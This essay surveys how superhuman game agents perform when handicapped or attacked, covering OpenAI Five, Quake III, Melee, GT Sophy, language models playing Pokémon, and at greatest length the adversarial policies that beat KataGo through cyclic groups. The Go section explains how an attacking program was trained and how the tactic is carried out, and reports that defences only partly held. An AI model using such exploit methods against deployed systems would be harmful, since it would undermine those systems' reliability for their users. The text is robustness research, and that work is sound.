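OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five from 18 to 21 April 2019 to find out whether people could learn to exploit the agents, because two games against OG were too few to tell. OpenAI Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4%. But people abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, some as soon as the teams had chosen their heroes. Without the abandoned games, its win rate was 99.0%.

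Twenty-nine teams beat OpenAI Five at least once. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019), one team had ten of the 42 human wins. The other 28 teams shared the remaining 32, so most of them won only once.

The ten wins came in a row, which is very unlikely to have been luck, since even a team with a 50% chance of winning each game would do that only about once in 1,000 attempts. Skill certainly helped. GamesBeat reports that the 115 players who beat the agents had an average rating of 6,500, and OpenAI had placed 5,500 at the 99th percentile. But OG's players were among the best in the world and had lost both their games, so the team with ten wins had probably found an exploit.

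Berner and colleagues don't describe how that team or the others won. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that OpenAI had switched off the agents' learning, so every team faced the same version and could repeat whatever had worked. This partly explains the wins, the first of which took about 459 games.

The agents' better-documented defeats suggest what a winning team might have looked for. Pajkatt used an unfamiliar item, visitors to The International used creep pulling, and the professionals in August 2018 won long games. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*, based on interviews with players and OpenAI engineers that month, quotes the view that nobody could beat the agents mechanically. People would have to use the fog, items and abilities in ways the agents did not expect.

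OpenAI Five could adjust its play during a game, for example by retreating to gather resources when it was behind. But it could not learn from a defeat, so its habits were the same in the tenth game against a team as in the first. A tweet quoted by Packt Hub (2019) compared it to an insect that can handle even unexpected events by instinct but cannot quickly learn new skills.

People adapt much faster than the agents. The winning team needed at most four days to find something that worked repeatedly against agents with thousands of years of experience. Further training had fixed the weakness that Pajkatt found in the bot, and it might have fixed this one too, but OpenAI had already decided to retire OpenAI Five from competition.

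## Agents slowed to human reflexes: Quake III, Super Smash Bros. and Gran Turismo

Researchers handicapped their agents in a shooting game, a fighting game and a racing game, mainly by slowing the agents' reactions. They published these tests between 2017 and 2022. OpenAI ran no such test on OpenAI Five.

A good handicap test limits the agent and keeps everything else the same, including the opponents. The experimenter can delay what the agent sees or does, make some of its shots miss, or cap how often it acts, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar. Ideally, the experimenter sets the limit by measuring people playing the same game.

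### Slowing a finished agent or training a new one

An experimenter can impose the limit on an agent that has finished training, or train a new agent under the limit from the start. The two methods can give very different results. In the first section's invented example, slowing the finished agent cuts its win rate from 81% to 38%. But a new agent that trained at human speed and learned to pick the better plan every time would win 80% of its games, so the same limit would seem to lower the win rate by only one percentage point.

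Both results would be correct. Slowing the finished agent shows how much it relied on its speed, which is what critics of AlphaStar's wins over MaNa wanted to know. Training a new agent with slowed reactions shows whether the method can produce a strong player without that speed.

Each test can also mislead. A finished agent has habits that suit its old speed, such as starting fights it can win only by reacting instantly. Once slowed, it loses some games because those habits no longer work, so its results understate how well a slow agent could play. A new agent trained with the delay may make up for its slower reactions with some other superhuman ability, such as perfect timing. If it plays badly, the cause may be a training method that handles delay poorly.

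### Quake III: fewer tags and slower agents

In Quake III's capture the flag, two teams each try to carry the other's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Players can tag opponents by shooting them, which sends those opponents back to their own base. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes DeepMind agents trained on randomly generated maps, so that they could not memorise a layout.

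The Quake III agents had less privileged access to the game than AlphaStar or OpenAI Five. They received a first-person image of 84 by 84 pixels 15 times a second, while people saw a sharper and smoother picture. In a tournament with 40 human players, teams of two agents still captured an average of 16 more flags per game than teams of two people.

The agents were also much quicker and more accurate at close range:

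| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Time from an opponent's appearance to an attempted tag | 258 ms | 559 ms |
| Time from an opponent's appearance to a successful tag | 233 ms | 627 ms |
| Tagging accuracy | 80% | 48% |
| Share of tags made at long range | 0.5% | 17% |

These times include turning and aiming as well as reacting. Part of the gap in accuracy may come from people choosing harder shots, since they made far more of their tags at long range. Strong human players were not significantly quicker than average ones, which suggests that other skills made them better.

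Jaderberg and colleagues first handicapped the trained agents by discarding some of their tags at random. Discarding four in ten would lower an accuracy of 80% to the human level of 48%. In games against scripted bots of medium skill, the agents' win rate fell from 100% to 90% when their accuracy fell from 80% to 40%. At human accuracy, the agents still won more often than people did, although their average lead in flags was about the same.

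Discarding tags also lengthened the time before the agents made a successful one. Their win rate did not change when this time averaged up to 375 ms, but it dropped to 85% at 448 ms. Even 448 ms is far below the 627 ms that people took, and the method stopped working once the researchers discarded more than nine tags in ten. It also imitated slow reactions poorly, because the agents could still see, turn and run away without any added delay.

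The choice of opponent weakens the test further. An agent that wins every game against a medium bot might still win them all after becoming much weaker. The results show that accurate tagging helped the agents and that they could beat these bots without it, but not how the handicapped agents would have done against the people in the tournament.

A later experiment did use human opponents. In *Capture the Flag*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) trained new agents that received every image 267 ms late, a delay of four observations at 15 a second. Strong human players won 21% of their games against these agents, and intermediate players won 12%. The delayed agents tagged opponents about as often as people did, but they picked up, captured and recovered flags more often. Their advantage seems to have come from how they moved around the map and when they decided to go for a flag.

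The delay was probably large enough for a reasonable comparison. If it added 267 ms to the earlier agents' 258 ms, the new agents would take 525 ms to attempt a tag, close to the human 559 ms. This is a rough estimate, because an agent that trains with a delay can learn to aim where it expects an opponent to appear. Equal numbers of tags also don't prove equal accuracy, since one side may have needed fewer attempts.

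People could beat even the original fast agents by learning their routes. Before the delay experiment, two professional games testers played a pair of these agents on one complex map and could win consistently after six hours. They studied and mapped the routes the agents used most, and talked constantly so that they could carry the flag along other routes. The same testers won only 25% of games on maps that changed every game, because the exploit worked only when they had time to learn the agents' routes. Against the delayed agents, testers looking for exploits won 30% of games.

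### How a delay changes the task

A simple way to delay an agent is to put its commands in a queue. Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum did this in *At Human Speed* (2018) for Super Smash Bros. Melee, a 2001 fighting game in which players try to knock each other off a platform. The agent adds each new command to the back of the queue, and the game carries out the one at the front.

Melee runs at 60 frames a second, so a 15-frame delay is 250 ms. Suppose an agent acts on every frame. If it sees frame 100 and presses a button, the press takes effect on frame 115. Meanwhile, the game carries out the 15 commands the agent sent on frames 85 to 99.

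Now suppose one of those commands is a jump that takes effect on frame 105. The agent sees its character standing on the ground, but by frame 115 the character will be in the air, where the same button may produce a different attack. To choose well, the agent has to predict where its earlier commands will have taken the character. It also has to guess what its opponent will do during those 15 frames, which it can't work out from its own commands.

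In principle, an agent can learn to do this from the old observation and the list of waiting commands, but the number of possible lists makes it difficult. Melee agents of this kind choose from 54 combinations of stick position and button, so with seven commands waiting there are 54⁷ possible lists, or about 1.3 trillion. Each may call for a different response to the same picture.

Firoiu and colleagues made the task easier by giving the agent a second neural network, *P*, that predicts the game one step ahead. The agent sees the state *s*₀ and has the commands *a*₀, *a*₁ and so on waiting. It calculates *s*₁ = *P*(*s*₀, *a*₀), then *s*₂ = *P*(*s*₁, *a*₁), and continues until it has used every waiting command. It then chooses its next command as if the final predicted state were the present. The predictor learns by comparing its forecasts with what happened. It treats the opponent as part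 of the environment and has no separate model of them.

People seem to solve the problem in a similar way. In an illusion called the flash-lag effect, they see a moving object slightly ahead of its true position, as if the brain were correcting for its own delay. Firoiu and colleagues suggest that this kind of prediction lets people catch a baseball or return a tennis serve despite their slow reactions.

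Delay also makes it harder to learn from rewards. If an agent lands a hit on frame 110, a command it sent on frame 100 cannot have caused the hit, because that command takes effect only on frame 115. Training should therefore credit each command only with rewards that arrive after it takes effect.

A delay can also change which tactics work. *Ripple* describes a bot for Rocket League, a car football game, that queues its actions for about 200 ms. A defender that reacts instantly can wait to see where the ball goes, so there is little point in trying to deceive it. With a delay, it has to commit earlier, and the bot's designer expected fake challenges to become more useful. An agent trained with a delay may therefore learn a different style of play, in which case its results are weak evidence of how the fast agent won.

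### Super Smash Bros. Melee: from 33 ms to human speed

*Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. Melee* (Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum, 2017) describes the first strong Melee agent, which trained mainly against old copies of itself. It read positions and speeds from the game's memory and reacted with almost no delay, in two frames (33 ms). The team took it to two major tournaments. In the published results, it came out ahead of each of ten players ranked from 16th to 70th, with 65 knockouts to their 36 in total.

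The agent played only as Captain Falcon, whose attacks take about 15 frames to land. The researchers point out that this made fast reactions less useful than they would have been with most other popular characters. But fast reactions still help a character with slow attacks dodge and punish an opponent's mistakes.

A simple trick beat the agent despite its fast reactions. When a player crouched at the edge of the platform, the agent did not attack and eventually fell off the other side. It had probably never encountered this behaviour in training, because the old copies of itself that it played against didn't do it. Networks trained against a more varied group of six characters did not show the same weakness.

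In the same paper, Firoiu and colleagues trained agents with a delay, and these were fairly strong at two or four frames but much weaker at around six to ten. The researchers suspected that the delay had made it harder for the agents to learn which commands earned a reward, rather than that skill at Melee depends on superhuman reflexes. The 2018 experiment supports the view that the training method was part of the problem.

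Firoiu and colleagues then trained agents with delays of six or seven steps, each lasting two frames. The wait between steps adds half a frame on average, so the total delays were 12.5 and 14.5 frames, or 208 and 242 ms. The agents played against Professor Pro, the best player in the United Kingdom and 41st in the world.

| Agent | Average delay | Training | Games won and lost |
|---|---|---|---|
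| Without prediction | 208 ms | 7 days | 0–6 |
| With prediction | 208 ms | 3 days | 3–5 |
| With prediction | 242 ms | 10 days | 2–5 |

The agents with prediction reacted at roughly human speed and still won five of 15 games against an elite player, so they must have learned a good deal that did not depend on fast reactions.

The games are weaker evidence that prediction itself made the difference. If the three wins at 208 ms had been spread at random across the 14 games, the agent without prediction would still have lost all six of its games about 15% of the time. Games between agents are more convincing. With a delay of four steps, an agent that predicted all four clearly beat one that predicted two and one that predicted none. But against the game's weak built-in opponent, prediction didn't help, and the extra calculation slowed training.

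The delay probably weakened the 2018 agents a lot, since their results in training fell steeply as it grew. But comparing their losses with the 2017 agent's wins doesn't isolate the value of fast reactions, because the two sets of agents also had different training methods and opponents. A better test would have matched Professor Pro against a third agent, trained in the same way as the 2018 agents but without a delay.

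Each extra step of delay also required another prediction, and an agent with nine steps of delay, about 300 ms, could not calculate fast enough to play in real time.

Later Melee agents have relied more on copying people. *Slippi-AI (Phillip II)*, by Firoiu under the name vladfi1, describes a successor that begins by imitating recorded human games and so plays much more like a person. He has been reluctant to release the trained agents in case people use them in online matches.

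*Behavior-cloned Super Smash Bros. Melee bots trained on human Slippi* documents a set of bots from 2026 that also learned from human recordings. Their reaction delay is set to 0, but this doesn't make them comparable to the 33 ms agent, because imitation can pass on human delays without a queue. If a person in the recordings blocks an attack 15 frames after it begins, a bot that copies the recording learns the same delay. Imitation doesn't guarantee human delays, because a bot may also learn to press a button as soon as the situation makes the press likely, and further training for wins could reward it for reacting sooner.

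### Gran Turismo: fast laps with a delay of 250 ms

Sony AI's GT Sophy is an agent for the racing simulator Gran Turismo Sport. In July 2021, three of the world's best players tried to beat its lap times, each on a different track. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) reports the results.

| Track | Driver | Driver's best lap | GT Sophy's lap | Difference |
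|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside | Emily Jones | 107.964 s | 106.417 s | 1.547 s |
| Maggiore | Valerio Gallo | 114.466 s | 114.249 s | 0.217 s |
| Sarthe | Igor Fraga | 194.888 s | 193.080 s | 1.808 s |

GT Sophy took 23 to 30 ms to receive an observation and respond. A referee objected that limiting it to ten decisions a second did not slow its reactions, because how often an agent acts is separate from how soon it reacts. The referee asked for a test with a delay of 250 ms, according to Nature's *Peer Review File*.

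Wurman and colleagues trained new agents for solo laps at Maggiore with added delays of 100, 200 and 250 ms. All three achieved superhuman lap times. The paper doesn't give each agent's time, so readers can't tell how much each delay slowed the agent. Maggiore was a demanding test, though, because people came closest to the original agent on that track.

The result makes sense because a solo lap leaves much less to guess than a Melee fight. At 200 km/h, a car travels about 14 metres in 250 ms, but the agent had an exact map of roughly the next six seconds of track. Nobody else was driving, so nearly everything that happened during the delay followed from the map, the car's movement and the agent's own commands.

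Human drivers provided separate evidence that GT Sophy had found better ways round the track. If people can copy a technique and go faster, it doesn't need superhuman reactions. The drivers could see a *ghost* of GT Sophy's car while they drove, and Jones noticed that it left the first corner faster because it braked earlier than she did. Gallo's best time at Maggiore later improved from 114.466 to 114.181 seconds, which was faster than GT Sophy's lap in the contest. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but Gallo's reflexes are unlikely to have changed much.

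Racing against other cars is a different task, and the agents that did so had no added delay. Four copies of GT Sophy lost a team event to four leading Japanese players by 86 points to 70 in July 2021, then won the rematch in October by 104 to 52. Between the two events, the researchers improved the training and enlarged the network. The agents' fast reactions were not enough to win in July, but the agents may still have needed them to win in October.

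The solo test can't settle this, as an example with an invented braking rate shows. Suppose the car in front brakes unexpectedly and slows by 20 metres per second every second. A driver who responds after 30 ms is by then approaching it at 0.6 metres per second, while one who responds after 250 ms is approaching at 5 metres per second (18 km/h) and is much more likely to hit it. Even small bumps can make a car lose control, and collisions can bring penalties.

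Replying to the referee, the researchers argued that people's smooth control, which the game reads 60 times a second, made up for GT Sophy's faster reactions. Their own tests weaken this argument. GT Sophy did not drive substantially better when it could act up to 60 times a second instead of ten, so the lower rate was not much of a handicap.

Another referee, J. Christian Gerdes, who had worked on full-size automated race cars, suggested a different handicap, which was to race people against earlier versions of GT Sophy whose lap times roughly matched their own. A car that is faster everywhere needs little skill at overtaking, because it only has to get in front once. With equal lap times, the agent would have to find the corners where it was quicker and plan a pass. The researchers could match the agent's overall pace to a person's this way without identifying every source of its speed.

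GT Sophy's remaining mistakes were in planning, and faster reactions would not have corrected them. It tended to overtake at the first opportunity on a straight, sometimes leaving its opponent enough room to pass it again. It also fought to pass cars that were about to serve a penalty, when it could have waited for them to slow down.

### What a human-sized delay leaves unequal

A fixed delay matches a person's average reaction time but not its variation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person's reactions average 250 ms with a standard deviation of 40 ms, while an agent always takes exactly 250 ms. If an attack lands after 16 frames, or 267 ms, the agent can block it every time and the person about two times in three. If it lands after 14 frames, or 233 ms, the agent can never block it by reacting, but the person can about one time in three.

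A consistent delay can therefore help or hurt the agent. An opponent who discovers the exact delay can keep using attacks that are slightly too fast for the agent. Varying the delay from one action to the next would remove both effects but make prediction harder.

A delayed agent also keeps its precise timing. Some Melee characters can make a low jump only if the player releases the jump button within two frames of pressing it. A queue delays the press and the release equally, so the interval between them stays exact. Madan notes that people cannot time their actions this precisely. The delayed Melee agents could also send a new command every two frames, or 1,800 a minute, while top StarCraft professionals rarely exceed 400.

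Attention is harder to equalise. GT Sophy received the position and speed of cars behind it as precisely as those of cars in front, whereas a person has to look in a mirror or change the view. It also received exact figures for the load and slip of each tyre, but it had no data on the kerbs or the ground beyond the track, and it could not control the gears. The Quake III agents came closest to equal attention, because they had to turn round to see what was behind them. Their success with a delay is therefore the strongest evidence of good decisions among the three results, even though the experiment with the delay did not also match their accuracy to a person's.

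According to the website Live in the Future, Ace, a more recent table tennis robot, takes roughly 20 ms to go from seeing the ball to hitting it, about 11 times faster than a competitive player reacts. It won three of five matches against elite amateurs, but despite its speed, it lost its first two against professionals, in April 2025.

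## Superhuman Go programs that lose to a simple tactic

Even with handicaps, the agents in Quake III, Melee and Gran Turismo kept some advantage in timing, accuracy or attention. Go is a turn-based game of perfect information, so programs have no such advantage. A program may calculate much faster than a person, but it uses that speed to choose its moves. If a Go program loses from a winning position, the likely cause is its judgement.

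The players place black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures and removes the whole group. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo is one of the strongest Go programs. The computer scientist David Wu first published it in 2019, and its code is public. Its neural network takes in the position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues estimate that the network alone plays like a weak professional.

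KataGo normally adds a search, which starts from the current position and follows a line of promising moves until it reaches a position it hasn't examined. The network evaluates that position, and the result raises or lowers the scores of the moves that led there. Each pass is called a *visit*. After hundreds or thousands of visits, KataGo usually plays the move it has explored most. KataGo learned by playing against itself and training the network to predict the winner and the moves its search preferred.

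Wang and colleagues estimate that the 2022 version was superhuman beyond about 128 visits per move. At 512 visits, it was more than 600 Elo points above the best human. A 600-point lead corresponds to winning about 97% of games.

The search depends on the network's estimates. If the network rates a losing position as an almost certain win, the search is unlikely to explore ways out until it reaches the loss itself.

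### Training a program to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained an attacking program by having it play against fixed copies of KataGo. The attacker started with a random network and learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first faced early, weak versions of KataGo, then later ones, and finally the latest version with more and more search.

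The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules in use. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing early, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

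They repeated the training against the protected version and got a different attacker, which captured large groups of stones. It needed about 14% of KataGo's training computation, and it also beat KataGo without the protection:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

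The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance, but the fall from 97.3% is too large for that. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, so that much search is impractical in a normal game.

### The ring of stones

The attacker wins by luring KataGo into building a *cyclic group*, a group whose stones form a closed ring. Wang and colleagues describe a typical game, in which KataGo made 1,600 visits per move:

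1. The attacker opens with poor moves. Before move 10, KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at over 90%.
2. At move 20, the attacker starts a small group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards this group is dead, meaning that it cannot avoid capture.
3. KataGo surrounds the small group, and its surrounding stones join up into a ring.
4. From move 74, the attacker slowly places stones around the outside of the ring. This takes more than 100 moves.
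5. The ring now has enemy stones both inside and outside it, and it is running out of liberties. KataGo could still save it with a simple move, but plays elsewhere.
6. At move 189, the attacker closes the last way out. The game goes on for another 109 moves, but KataGo has no chance of recovering.

The attacker surrounds the ring of stones that KataGo has formed around one of the attacker's groups. In the games it loses, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

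The researchers checked that the ring itself causes the misjudgement. In one constructed position, they swapped the colours of two stones, which broke the ring without changing the score, any group's liberties or the best next moves. But many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. Wu suggested that the network had learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe, which fails on larger groups. Cyclic groups are rare in normal play, so training against itself did little to correct the method.

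### A person learns the tactic

The attacker had one unusual source of knowledge, because it could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This was information about the opponent rather than the board, but it might still have explained the wins.

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, showed that a person could use the tactic without help from a computer. He learned it by studying the attacker's games. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* puts him at about sixth-dan amateur, roughly equivalent to an international master in chess. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest available on the KGS Go server. He also won games in which the program started with three, five and nine extra stones. With nine extra stones, a human professional would beat almost any opponent.

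Pelrine also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move. Other people have since used the tactic against several more programs. The attacker itself, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against another program, ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either program.

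The Chinese champion Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, described a similar method on a livestream in 2026. According to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he said that people can beat the top programs by "playing dumb" and making messy moves, even after giving them nine stones. The article doesn't name the cyclic group, but it describes people copying a weak program that beats strong ones, which is consistent with that tactic. Ke also made the untested claim that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo had he known the trick.

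### Why this is a reasoning failure

KataGo had all the information it needed and many turns to save the ring. Wang and colleagues think that even someone who has played for a few months might find the saving move.

The attacker beat KataGo despite being a weak player in general. Its 97.3% win rate, taken alone, would put it about 620 Elo points above KataGo, but over more than 2,300 public games on KGS it ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The attacker was at some disadvantage against people because it chose its moves as if they would reply the way KataGo does, though Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped much.

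The results are circular, as in rock-paper-scissors, because the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and ordinary amateurs beat the attacker. A specific fault in KataGo can explain all of these results, whereas giving each player a single rating cannot.

KataGo makes the mistake less often when it searches more. Pelrine picked ten positions in which KataGo had its last chance to win. It chose a losing move in all ten with the original 1,600 visits, but found a winning move in five with 50,000 visits and in eight with 500,000.

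KataGo's problem was its faulty estimate of the position, not just a lack of time to calculate. Beginners can save the ring without examining thousands of positions because they can see that it is in danger. More search partly makes up for KataGo's faulty estimate by looking far enough ahead to reach the capture.

The attacker also learned to set up the capture further in advance, making it harder for KataGo to foresee. In games it won against KataGo at 1,600 visits, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win. At 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. The researchers took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits and gave it 1 billion visits for each position. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

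These wins are much stronger evidence of an exploit than MaNa's single win over AlphaStar, because the tactic has worked in thousands of games and for different attackers.

### Attempts to repair the fault

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions with cyclic groups. By May 2023, the original attacker could not win any of 50 games against the new version at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

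*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One defence alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The final version of KataGo beat all the earlier attackers, but not the last one or a new one trained separately.

KataGo's convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might have explained why it misjudged large rings. The researchers also trained a new program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board more directly. They estimated that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

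| Program | Attack | Attacker's win rate at 512 visits | At 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | – | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last attacker | – | 59% | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New attacker | 81% | 4% | – |
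| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | – | – | 78% |

All but one of these attacks used cyclic groups. They varied the size of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it, and these changes got past a defence that had worked against earlier versions. Tseng and colleagues say people find the variants about equally easy to deal with. The defended programs seem to have learned to handle particular rings without learning how to handle cyclic groups in general.

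The exception was the "gift" attack, which *Beyond the Board* (2024) explains. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then tries to recapture, but the rules forbid the move because it would repeat an earlier position. The attacker uses the delay to rescue a group that had seemed dead. KataGo's network receives an input that marks the moves this rule forbids, so missing information can't explain this mistake either.

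The vision transformer's defeats make it unlikely that convolutional networks are the sole cause. Even without further training, the original attacker won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play training, in which a program only plays an opponent with the same blind spot. They haven't tested this by training an equally strong program another way. They also mention a hybrid of the two kinds of network that resisted cyclic positions better but remained vulnerable.

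The defences did make attacks harder. The new attacker won 81% of its games at 512 visits but very few at 4,096. Pelrine beat the December 2023 version of KataGo by hand when it used a single visit, but *Adversarial policies in Go* notes that more search demands more precision, which people find difficult to learn.

Attackers also took a lot of computation to train. In the nine-round defence, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think that a Go program might become fully resistant if it trained against enough different attacks, which would require finding them with less computation. The attacks on KataGo used between 5% and 26% as much computation as the programs they beat. The attacker that beat the vision transformer used more than four times as much as its opponent, though most of that went into the original attacker it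 was based on.

### Average strength and worst-case strength

Every player has weaknesses, and a rating is meant to average over them. On this view, KataGo's losses to a strange tactic matter no more than a champion's poor record in one opening. KataGo's rating did predict the results of ordinary games well. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these faults before their work.

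In normal play, KataGo is still far stronger than any human. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player in the world, beat it 2–1 in July 2026. But Shin started each game with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). KataGo also had only 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours per game. Even so, few people in the Go world had expected Shin to win. Pelrine, a much weaker player, had beaten a KataGo-based program after giving it a nine-stone advantage.

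A program's average win rate depends on who its opponents are and what they know. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program wins 99% of its games against people who don't know a certain tactic and 3% against those who do. It wins 98.9% of its games overall if one opponent in 1,000 knows the tactic, but 51% if half of them do, even though it plays the same way in both cases.

KataGo, like OpenAI Five, can't learn from a defeat until someone retrains it, so an opponent who knows the tactic can use it in every game. A human champion who keeps losing in one opening can study it or avoid it. KataGo's fault is also much worse than a champion's weak opening, because it lets a novice-level program win.

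Tseng and colleagues propose a standard that separates this kind of fault from ordinary weaknesses. A program is *human-robust* if a person of ordinary skill could not, at any point in its games, take over some of its decisions and consistently get a substantially better result. An observer who knows everything about the game chooses when the person takes over, but the person has no hindsight. A program can meet this standard and still lose to a stronger player, since an ordinary person would do no better. None of the defended programs met it, because an amateur can block these attacks virtually every time.

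Wu told *Scientific American* ("Can AI Be Superhuman?") that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Adam Gleave, who worked on both sets of attacks, has started to call them "typically superhuman". People rarely beat these programs without a special tactic, so these descriptions are fairer than saying that no Go program is superhuman. KataGo's average strength is a reasonable guide for someone who uses it to study ordinary games, but a poor guide to how it will do in a match against an opponent who can prepare.

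Worst-case strength has to be measured separately. *GARIP* (2026), a paper on self-play training, scores programs for Connect Four, Othello and other board games by training a new opponent against each finished program and recording how often the opponent wins. By this measure, the May 2024 version of KataGo loses at least 75% of its games at 4,096 visits, and a better attacker might beat it more often.

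## Language models playing games while the clock is stopped

Game-playing agents built on language models, which are programs trained mainly on text, are too slow rather than too fast. AlphaStar reacted in about 350 ms in its matches against professionals. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, on simple video games and found that it took about 19 seconds per response, long enough for a racing car to leave the track or a fight to end.

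Many tests therefore stop the game while the model thinks. According to *System1-Arena* (2026), most benchmarks for text games, web agents and reinforcement learning pause the environment during each decision. A slow agent can then think for as long as it needs, which a person playing in real time cannot do. The pause removes most of the difficulty of reacting and aiming in a shooting game, but it gives hardly any advantage in a turn-based game, where a person can also stop to think.

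### Pokémon and the software around the model

The early Pokémon games, in which the player explores a world, trains creatures and earns badges by winning battles, are mostly turn-based. An opponent in a battle waits for the player's choice, and almost nothing happens on the map while the player stands still. A person can take as long as they like over a move without being penalised, so when a language model finishes Pokémon, the main doubt is about its harness, the software that describes the game to it, stores its notes and turns its answers into moves.

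A harness can take over quite different parts of the work:

| What the harness supplies | What the model no longer has to do |
|---|---|
| Data from the game's memory | Read its position, health and items from the picture |
| A map of explored squares | Remember where it has been |
| Stored notes | Keep plans and facts in view over thousands of moves |
| A route-finding tool | Work out a path around obstacles |
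| A calculator or code | Do arithmetic or try out sequences of moves |

A harness that supplies only screenshots leaves all of this to the model. Data read from the game's memory can also include information hidden from the player, such as the contents of a room the player has not entered, unless the programmer filters it out.

In 2025, Anthropic gave its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet screenshots, a simple memory, and commands to press buttons and move around the screen, and the model won three of the eight badges in Pokémon Red. A few months later, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, a nearly identical game. Independent developer Joel Zhang built its harness, which translated data from the game's memory into text, kept a map, and let the model call on specialised helpers for finding routes and solving boulder puzzles. Zhang asked viewers not to treat the run as a benchmark or compare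 it directly with Claude's, because the two models had different tools and received different information.

According to Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5, the first completed run took 813 hours, during which Zhang was still changing the harness. A later run with a fixed harness took about half as long, but it also used a newer version of the model, so the shorter time can't be attributed to either change alone.

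Counting moves instead of hours doesn't make the comparison fair. If a character has to walk 12 squares around a lake, a model that presses one button per response needs 12 responses, while a model with a route-finding tool needs one. The second model's log is shorter even if both chose the same destination for the same reason. Two completed runs of Pokémon are comparable only if the harnesses are the same, or if someone has measured the effect of the difference.

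Models make some errors even when the harness gives them a lot of help. Google's report describes Gemini looking for tea to get past a guard, which is the solution in a later remake, but the item doesn't exist in Pokémon Blue. A better picture or more time wouldn't have corrected this, because the model was using knowledge of the wrong game.

By September 2026 a model could write its own harness. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won NetHack, a notoriously difficult dungeon game that runs in a text terminal, on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns. In January Kenny had believed that a model would need a carefully handmade harness to win, but Astra wrote this one without any code from Kenny. Astra's harness added structure to the terminal's text, sent several key presses at once, ran helper programs for tedious tasks and kept its memory in files.

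Astra also had access to NetHack's source code, which contains the exact rules but not what is behind the next door in a particular game. That makes the access more like an open-book exam than a view of the hidden map. A person who wins without the code has done something harder. Helper programs raise a similar issue in the card game Balatro. Tom's Hardware's *AI enthusiast builds GPT-6 Astra-powered bot* reports that a bot built on Astra repeatedly beat the game's hardest difficulty while using Python for its calculations. But Astra wrote its NetHack tools itself, so those tools are also evidence of its ability, unlike tools that a developer supplies.

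### ARC-AGI-3: counting actions instead of seconds

ARC Prize has measured how much a harness affects performance by running one model through the same games with two different harnesses. Its test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of abstract turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the test measures how many actions a player needs, not how long the player thinks.

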